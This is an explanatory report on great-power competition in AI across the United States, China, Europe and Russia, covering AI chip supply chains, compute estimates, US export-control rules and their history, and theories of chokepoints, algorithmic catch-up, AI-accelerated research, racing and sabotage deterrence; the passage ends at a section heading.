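# Great-power competition in AI: computing power, chip export controls and regulation in the United States, China, Europe and Russia

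## Chips, computing power and what the four powers compete for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that until recently required a person, such as writing, programming or recognising images. The United States, China, Europe (chiefly the European Union) and Russia compete to build the most capable AI systems and to use them in their economies and armed forces. Policymakers in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere regard chips and AI as critical to future economic competitiveness, national security and global leadership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

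Much of the competition depends on specialised chips, the only hardware fast enough for the enormous amount of calculation that current AI needs. A handful of companies make these chips, and the US government limits who may buy them. There is disagreement over how much access to these chips explains each power's position, and how much the strictness of its AI laws does.

### Training and running a model

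An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. To train a language model, a developer starts with random numbers and feeds in text. The program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures its error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the trained model is called inference, and the parameters stay fixed while the program uses them to answer.

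Training and running an AI model both consist of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running takes about two. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The H100, a widely used AI chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, but perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 475 years to train the model, and ten thousand working together would need about 17 days.

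Producing a single answer takes very little calculation compared with training a model, but a popular service produces answers all day for millions of people, so it still needs chips after training ends. Developers also use chips for experiments that never become products. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation available for all these uses. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, produces many of the available estimates of who has how many chips.

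### What an AI chip consists of

An ordinary processor works through varied instructions quickly, a few at a time, while an AI chip does a vast number of simple multiplications and additions at once. The product people call a "chip" is a package containing several pieces of silicon.

The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's parameters and feed them to it. Both rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of tiny wires that connect them. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI's 2026 study of the Chinese company Huawei, so newer designs place several dies side by side. The H100 has one logic die and five memory stacks. The later H200 has the same die with six stacks of better memory, which makes it superior at running models, according to IFP, a Washington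 think tank. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large dies to eight stacks.

The speed at which a chip can run a model depends heavily on its memory. The chip first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second, so it can read all the parameters 40 times a second. The 950PR has the same logic die, and therefore the same capacity for arithmetic, but it moves only 1.6 terabytes a second, enough for 16 readings. These figures are the maximum tokens per second for one stream of text, though operators use each reading to serve many users. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage, most likely because it could not get enough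 high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all its chips.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs the H200 but owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry that makes chips for other companies. TSMC prints the circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the logic die in the finished package. The whole process takes months. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before shipment.

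A shortage at any of these steps can delay the rest. Memory has lately been in the shortest supply, and all three big suppliers have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the ASML machines.

American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC and from foreign HBM, so SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the logic dies for its chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses an older kind of ultraviolet light and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. The memory increasingly comes from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which began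 to expand its HBM production only recently.

| Step | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei (China) |
| Logic die | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China), earlier also TSMC |
| Lithography machines | ASML's EUV machines (Netherlands) | Older machines, no EUV |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and the smaller XMC (China), foreign stockpiles, smuggled stacks |
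| Joining the parts | TSMC | Huawei's manufacturing partners |

The Chinese chips in the right-hand column rely partly on foreign parts. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled foreign parts, some of them smuggled, so counts of its chips from that year don't measure what China could make alone.

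### Counting chips and controlling them

Chips differ so much in processing power that analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same theoretical performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which is good enough for AI) by the H100's. By this measure, an Ascend 950 is equivalent to roughly half an H100. US export rules use a closely related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000.

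The H100-equivalent is a flawed unit because it leaves out memory. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance but a great deal of memory bandwidth. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models, so the unit understates how much these chips add to China's computing power. It probably overstates what Huawei's chips add, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's and gets less out of the same hardware.

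An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending a good, software or technology to certain places or users. The chip supply chain's most important factories and machines are outside the United States, so controls on American exports alone would do little to restrict chips from Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends the controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. Under the regulations of BIS, the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, the rule generally applies to a foreign-made item only if it meets two conditions: a product scope (what the item is and what technology went into it) and a country scope (where it is going, or who is involved). American design software and factory tools are so common in the industry that TSMC needs the US government's permission to ship an advanced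 AI chip from Taiwan to Shanghai.

Controls on shipments do not cover remote access, in which a company rents chips in a data centre abroad and uses them over a network. They also do not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A Russian company can download a Chinese or American open-weight model in an afternoon, but it still needs chips to run the model and far more of them to train a better one.

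### Four meanings of "ahead"

Claims that one country is "winning" at AI often disagree because they are about different things.

Countries compete to have the best models. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and the usual measure of the distance between countries is lag, the number of months between the release of an American model and that of the first Chinese (or other) model of equal measured ability. Lag is useful because anyone with access to two models can test them, but it is a poor measure of how many people a country can serve with its model, or at what price.

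The United States has far more AI computing power than any other country. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. About 18% went to the rest of the world, including Europe and Russia. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The two figures for China need not conflict, because the first counts chips by location and the second by owner. Neither measures who uses the chips, so a Chinese company that rents a thousand chips in Malaysia adds nothing to China's share in either figure.

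The four powers also compete for the widest use of their AI, meaning how many people and businesses work with it. Much of the economic gain presumably depends on this, and a country could achieve it with models somewhat behind the best. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, earn together from AI. But revenue probably understates how widely Chinese models have spread, because several Chinese laboratories give their models away as open weights, and free downloads bring in no money.

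Military advantage is the hardest to observe, because armies do not publish test scores. It is also one of the stated reasons for the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes them as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models with both military and civilian purposes. The country with the best chatbot may not have the best military AI, since a small model that runs inside a drone may matter more on a battlefield than a large one in a data centre. A lead in compute could turn into a military lead, but that depends on procurement, data and training as much as on chips.

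### Chip access and regulation in the four powers

Chip access and strictness of regulation do not vary together across the four powers, so comparing them helps test whether either factor alone explains who leads in AI. Europe has better access to chips than China but is not well ahead of it, so chip access alone is not enough. Light regulation is not enough either, since Russia regulates AI less strictly than Europe and is not ahead of it. Because the four also differ in money, talent, electricity and other ways, the comparison can more easily rule out a simple explanation than prove one.

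**The United States** has the best access to chips. Its companies design and own most of them, and American laboratories need no export licence to buy Nvidia's newest products. They are limited by supply, price and electricity. US regulation is light by European standards, with no general AI statute like the EU's and much left to the individual states.

**China** has limited access to advanced chips and strict rules on AI at home. The United States bans sales of the most advanced chips to China. In January 2026 BIS (2026) allowed case-by-case sales of the older H200. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That leaves domestic chips, existing stocks, smuggling and renting chips abroad, though a new American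 rule has restricted such rentals since November. Within China, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the state before offering a chatbot to the public, and the state holds them responsible for what the chatbot writes.

**Europe** has open access to chips and strict rules on AI. The November rule added licence requirements for five countries, none of them in the EU, and formally scrapped an earlier plan for worldwide licensing. Europe has ASML, but no designer of AI chips on the scale of Nvidia or even Huawei. The EU's AI Act, a binding law from 2024, imposes stricter duties on developers and users of AI as the risk increases, including special duties for makers of general-purpose models.

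**Russia** has the worst access to chips of the four powers, and light rules. The American chip controls apply to it as a country under a US arms embargo, and the new limits on remote access cover it along with China, Iran and Cuba, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Unlike China, it has no domestic equivalent of Huawei or SMIC. Its government has for years preferred a national strategy, a voluntary code of ethics and trial zones that exempt companies from ordinary rules.

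## What theory says about turning computing power into an advantage

A stock of chips gives a country an advantage only if its rivals can't get chips some other way and the extra computing power produces something they can't soon match with less. Political scientists have mostly studied the first condition, and AI researchers the second.

### Cutting a rival off from a hub

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how a state exploits other countries' dependence. In many global networks, a few hubs come to have far more connections than the rest. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub if it has effective legal authority over it and the domestic institutions to use that authority. The state can then gather information from what passes through the hub or cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). They tested the argument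 on two cases in which US authority and institutions differed: SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, and the internet. Both cases matched their expectations, which makes the argument plausible, but two cases can't show how often cutting someone off works.

AI chips fit the theory of weaponized interdependence well. TSMC, ASML and the three big memory makers are the hubs, and BIS uses the legal authority that the foreign direct product rule supplies. But Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept by the bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its place in a network, whereas the chip controls mostly aim to deny China computing power, whatever it might offer in return. The controls should therefore be judged by how much computing power China ends up with, and when.

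Targets of a cut-off respond by building substitutes, and the cut-off helps them do so. While Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, few had a reason to buy Huawei's. A ban gives Huawei customers it could not otherwise have won, along with their revenue and feedback on its software. Third countries that fear the same treatment also have a reason to stop relying on the hub.

Chinese companies can replace some foreign technology faster than others. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Huawei's plan to design American components out of its whole supply chain. Huawei replaced Google's Android with its own HarmonyOS after 2019, but it could build on open-source software. Chip-design programs are much harder to replace because they contain proprietary algorithms and decades of manufacturing know-how. The Chinese chipmaker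 SMIC reached the 7-nanometre class in 2022 without EUV machines, which few experts had expected. Losing access to foreign technology has so far hurt Chinese companies, but they have developed alternatives, most slowly where the technology is hardest to copy. Other countries in turn depend on China for rare earths, and in 2025 it began to require licences for exporting several of them.

### How long a chip shortage delays a rival

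Farrell and Newman's theory has no measure of what the target loses while it builds substitutes. For AI, that loss can be measured in months of delay, because training a model of a given ability takes less computation every year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability, and then used the equation

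C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is the benefit of extra computing power, and b is the quality of the methods. They got k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since within each generation Meta used the same recipe at several sizes. It averaged 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

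Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a tenth of the computing power that an American one used to reach a given ability. It has to wait until better methods cut the requirement tenfold. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, that takes ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

This assumes that better methods reach the Chinese laboratory at once and that its computing power stays fixed. But Our World in Data estimates that the computing power used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If both sides continue at that rate, the Chinese laboratory gains a factor of 6 × 4.3, or about 26, each year and reaches the leader's old level in 8.5 months.

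| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Delay from a tenfold shortage, follower's computing power constant | Delay if both sides' computing power grows 4.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 43 months | 13 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8.5 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

Ho and colleagues give a wide range, from 1 to 50. At 1, the methods don't improve at all, so a follower can't catch up without more chips. The factor of 3 is an older estimate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still uses.

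The 1.9 figure follows from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, by Patel and Han (2026), who trained small models with combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model design. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model, and left out the later stages of training, so the rate at the frontier is probably higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a far higher figure for developers catching up with an earlier leader. One reader objected that this figure depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used huge amounts of computing power to compensate for inefficient methods. Such models are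 easy to catch up with, but that is little evidence of how easy it is to catch an efficient leader.

Better methods don't close the gap, because the leader uses them too. If both sides have the same b, the difference in their abilities is k ln 10, or 0.39 units, however high b rises. That is roughly the distance between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 on the same scale. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, so the follower stays about eight months behind as long as the tenfold shortage lasts. Controls could therefore keep the United States some months ahead for years, but they will not keep a particular ability out of China for good.

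The leader may even gain more than the follower. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM networks grows with scale.

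But a developer with better methods can make up for a smaller training run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the data that Our World in Data presents, the highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that estimate is right (outsiders' estimates for Claude were typically too high), Anthropic competed at the frontier with a ninth of OpenAI's training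 computation or less. If the two companies' methods had been equally good, Anthropic would have been about eight months behind.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days at 40% of their peak speed. China can probably assemble a cluster of that size already, so CSIS argues that national totals matter less than how many chips a country can concentrate in one laboratory. CSIS expects concentrating chips to stop working around 2030 if a single frontier model then needs millions of them. If a 10²⁶-operation run is within China's reach, the chip shortage must hurt it mostly in serving users and in running the experiments that produce better methods.

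### Feedback from AI that speeds up AI research

AI does a growing share of those experiments. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, a small lead of eight months could widen.

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports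 that METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analysed the tests, and that the figure was 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace the reasoning.

Anthropic's jump in late 2025 may have a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's jump shouldn't be the same gain arriving later. If it is, the pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas feedback should increase it further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,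 expects it to increase, because METR observed no bottlenecks and a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully runs its own improvement less than a year away. Another year of data should show which explanation is right.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but divides the credit differently. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and when AI makes researchers more productive a company has good reason to buy more chips for them. Counting those chips brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli borrows a formula in which

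software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

The exponents are assumptions, but they illustrate how much a chip shortage might slow a follower. With equal labour and a tenth of the computing power, a laboratory would progress at 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of the leader's speed. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as much labour, which is conceivable today because China has many engineers. But AI researchers also need chips, so as they replace human researchers, a shortage of chips becomes a shortage of labour too. If AI did all the research labour, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips would progress at a tenth of its speed.

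This also explains how Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the recent gains and still call computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Followers get part of the benefit without running those experiments, by reading papers and studying released models. This is a problem for the feedback theory, because nobody knows how much of a fast-moving leader's knowledge reaches its followers.

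### How a race affects safety

If a lead in AI reinforces itself, arriving first would be very valuable, and rivals might skip precautions to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

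Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its probability of avoiding disaster, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins. Overtaking is worthwhile only when s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at full safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader accepts a 60% risk of disaster.

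Averaging over all possible draws gives the risk of the race as a whole. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

A third competitor raises the risk in every row. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But extra teams can lower the risk slightly if teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

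Nobody has measured µ or e, so the percentages show only the direction of each effect. The model also has a single prize, a single round and no regulator to set a minimum for s, and every precaution in it reduces speed. A reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that developers may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all.

People can use s = Δ/e to argue for or against chip controls. Controls that widen the American lead let American laboratories be more careful, but controls that increase hostility have the opposite effect. With made-up numbers, if controls raised the lead (Δ) from 0.3 to 0.4 and hostility (e) from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety level (s) would fall from 0.50 to 0.44. The team in second place may be another American company, in which case the lead over China doesn't help.

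The effect of knowing rivals' progress is now a practical matter. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss (how badly its raw models predict text) and proposed that laboratories stop at common limits until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's record in reply. In the race model, such openness alone makes things worse. But rivals would struggle to agree on limits without it, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy hinders trust.

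### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, doubt that rivals would let anyone finish such a race. If a state saw a rival close to building AI strong enough to dominate it, they argue, it would sabotage the project. It could start with spying, go on to covert cyberattacks on training runs and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Since every state knows this, none can safely bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a huge data centre is partly a liability, because it is easy to find and hit.

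Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until it has clearly been attacked, but a state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, based on an estimate of its progress that may be wrong. Outsiders overestimated the computing power used to train Claude even while Anthropic was selling the models openly. China could hide computing clusters in aluminium smelters or near large dams, and CSIS thinks Washington might learn of a Chinese breakthrough one or two years late. Sabotage may also only delay a project, as the Stuxnet malware did when it damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2010. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country isn't very credible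 either. The theory is more convincing about espionage and cyberattacks, which states carry out anyway, than about the stable balance that is supposed to follow.

### Wide adoption instead of first invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power only when a whole economy adopts them, which takes decades. The country that spreads the technology most widely gains the advantage, even if another country invented it. Ding therefore thinks it is misleading to describe the competition as a race to a breakthrough.

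Ding's evidence is historical. Germany led in much of chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering through many industries. In the 1980s Japan took over much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. Ding attributes Japan's failure to do so to American businesses' wider use of computers. In both cases Ding gives much of the credit to institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, more than to a few brilliant scientists.

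These are only a few cases, and the United States also differed from Germany and Japan in size and resources. AI may also differ from older technologies such as electricity because AI does research on AI. If that feedback is strong enough, an inventor could pull far ahead before anyone else had time to adopt the technology. If it is not, Ding's argument looks strong, since open-weight models already let a country use AI that it could not have trained.

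Adoption also needs chips, and a country with fewer chips can't close this gap by waiting. Better methods let a follower reach an old level of ability after some months, but they also reduce the computing power the leader needs to answer each question. A country with a tenth of the chips can therefore still serve only about a tenth as many users with the same model.

### What the theories predict for the four powers

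| Theory | United States | China | Europe | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponized interdependence | Strong now, weaker as targets leave its hubs | Short of chips until it has substitutes | Supplied while it is an ally, with some leverage through ASML | Cut off, with little industry to build substitutes on |
| Falling costs | Months ahead while the chip gap lasts | Reaches each level about a year later | Near the frontier if it buys enough chips | Years late on its own chips |
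| AI-accelerated research | A growing lead | Falls further behind | Falls further behind | Out of contention |
| Race model | Careful only with a wide lead and little hostility | Tempted to cut corners when close behind | Safer if it stays out or joins a common project | Little effect unless it becomes a serious competitor |
| Sabotage | Can't safely try for dominance | Spies and threatens, and has the same problem | Dependent on allies for deterrence | Can spoil a race it can't win |
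| Wide adoption | Ahead if ordinary businesses use AI | Could overtake with slightly weaker models | Could do well with foreign models | Limited by chips and skills |

The theories make different, testable predictions about China. Under the falling-cost theory, if Chinese and American developers have equally good methods, China's measured lag behind the United States should stay at a steady number of months while the chip gap lasts. Feedback should make the lag grow. If it shrinks, Chinese developers have found substitutes for American chips, better methods, or ways to copy.

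Most of these theories leave out regulation, although strict rules might explain why Europe has few leading models despite its open access to chips. Regulation fits most easily into Ding's theory and the race model. In Ding's theory, rules could slow adoption, or speed it up if they made businesses trust AI more. In the race model, they could set a minimum for s, which the model lacks.

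## What the export rules forbid and how they changed

The size of China's chip shortage depends on export rules that Washington has rewritten almost every year since 2018. Most of the changes closed loopholes in the previous version. Others loosened the rules, usually because Nvidia wanted to sell in China or because the United States needed Chinese minerals.

### From one company to a whole country

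In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML, which needed a Dutch licence to export it. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the licence lapse. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. No American rule forbade the sale, so this restriction, probably the most damaging one on Chinese chipmaking, began as a decision by an American ally.

The United States acted alone against Huawei. In May 2019 BIS put the company on the Entity List, which meant that suppliers needed a licence to send it any goods under US jurisdiction. Huawei still got its best chips, because TSMC made them in Taiwan, and foreign products with less than 25% American content by value generally fell outside US jurisdiction. In May 2020 BIS therefore applied the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy similar chips from other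 designers, so in August BIS extended the rule to any chip made with American technology and destined for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

BIS listed SMIC that December, but its policy of almost always refusing export licences covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometres or below. Most factory tools work for several generations of chips, so SMIC could keep buying many of them.

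### The performance threshold

Any Chinese company that was not on the list could still buy Nvidia's best chips. On 7 October 2022 BIS began restricting chip exports to all of China based on the chips' performance. In a later summary, BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. The rules also required licences for equipment going to China's most advanced factories and barred Americans from supporting those factories without permission.

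In full, the formula for total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step contains two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Manufacturers usually advertise operations per second, so their figures already include the 2. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest result counts. The rate must be for ordinary "dense" arithmetic, not the doubled rates Nvidia also advertises, which assume that half of a model's numbers are zero.

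| Chip | Peak rate (trillions of operations a second) | Bit length | TPP | TPP per mm² of logic die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| H20 (for China) | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

In 2022 a chip needed a licence if it reached 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 only just met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 at the precisions used for AI but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year.

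In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on data exchange. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under the controls, as was a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips into the equivalent of a large one. Exporters also had to notify BIS before selling chips in a middle group, which started at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next Chinese product, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it fell just below both notification thresholds.

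BIS released three rules that day, covering chips, factory equipment and additions to the Entity List, according to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*. The additions included the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, which lost access to TSMC. The chip rule also extended license requirements to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters were in China.

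### Dutch and Japanese machines

American companies make many of the machines in a chip factory, but ASML leads in lithography, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon are also strong competitors. If American companies alone had stopped selling to SMIC, it could have bought many substitutes elsewhere. The American, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's better immersion machines, which use the older ultraviolet light. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules named China.

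The controls still did not cover slightly older ASML machines, which SMIC could also use to make advanced chips by exposing each layer several times. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over these machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Dutch government took over the licensing of two such models in September 2024, so ASML no longer had to apply in Washington for them.

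Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, objected that China would develop the machines itself if it couldn't buy them. The companies also argued that they would lose revenue they needed for research. Machines ASML had already delivered stayed in Chinese factories, and ASML could still service many of them.

### Memory and foundries

By late 2024 the rules covered finished AI chips and most of the machines for making them, but Huawei could still buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its own chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, a rule from 2 December 2024, stopped this. It requires a licence for memory stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded this limit, and HBM3 transfers roughly 7. The licence requirement also applies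 to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule.

The same package created eight new categories of controlled goods for memory, equipment and related software, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List, most of them connected with Chinese chipmaking, according to Friedman and O'Casey's *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS exempted exporters in Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own equipment controls, from its new foreign direct product rules on equipment.

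Front companies were still a problem. TSMC had made logic dies for a customer that presented itself as an unrelated designer, and the dies ended up in Huawei's chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that any logic chip of about the 16-nanometre class or finer is a restricted AI chip. The customer can overcome this presumption if it is an approved designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, presumably because ordinary phone and computer chips keep gaining transistors.

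### A worldwide licence that never took effect

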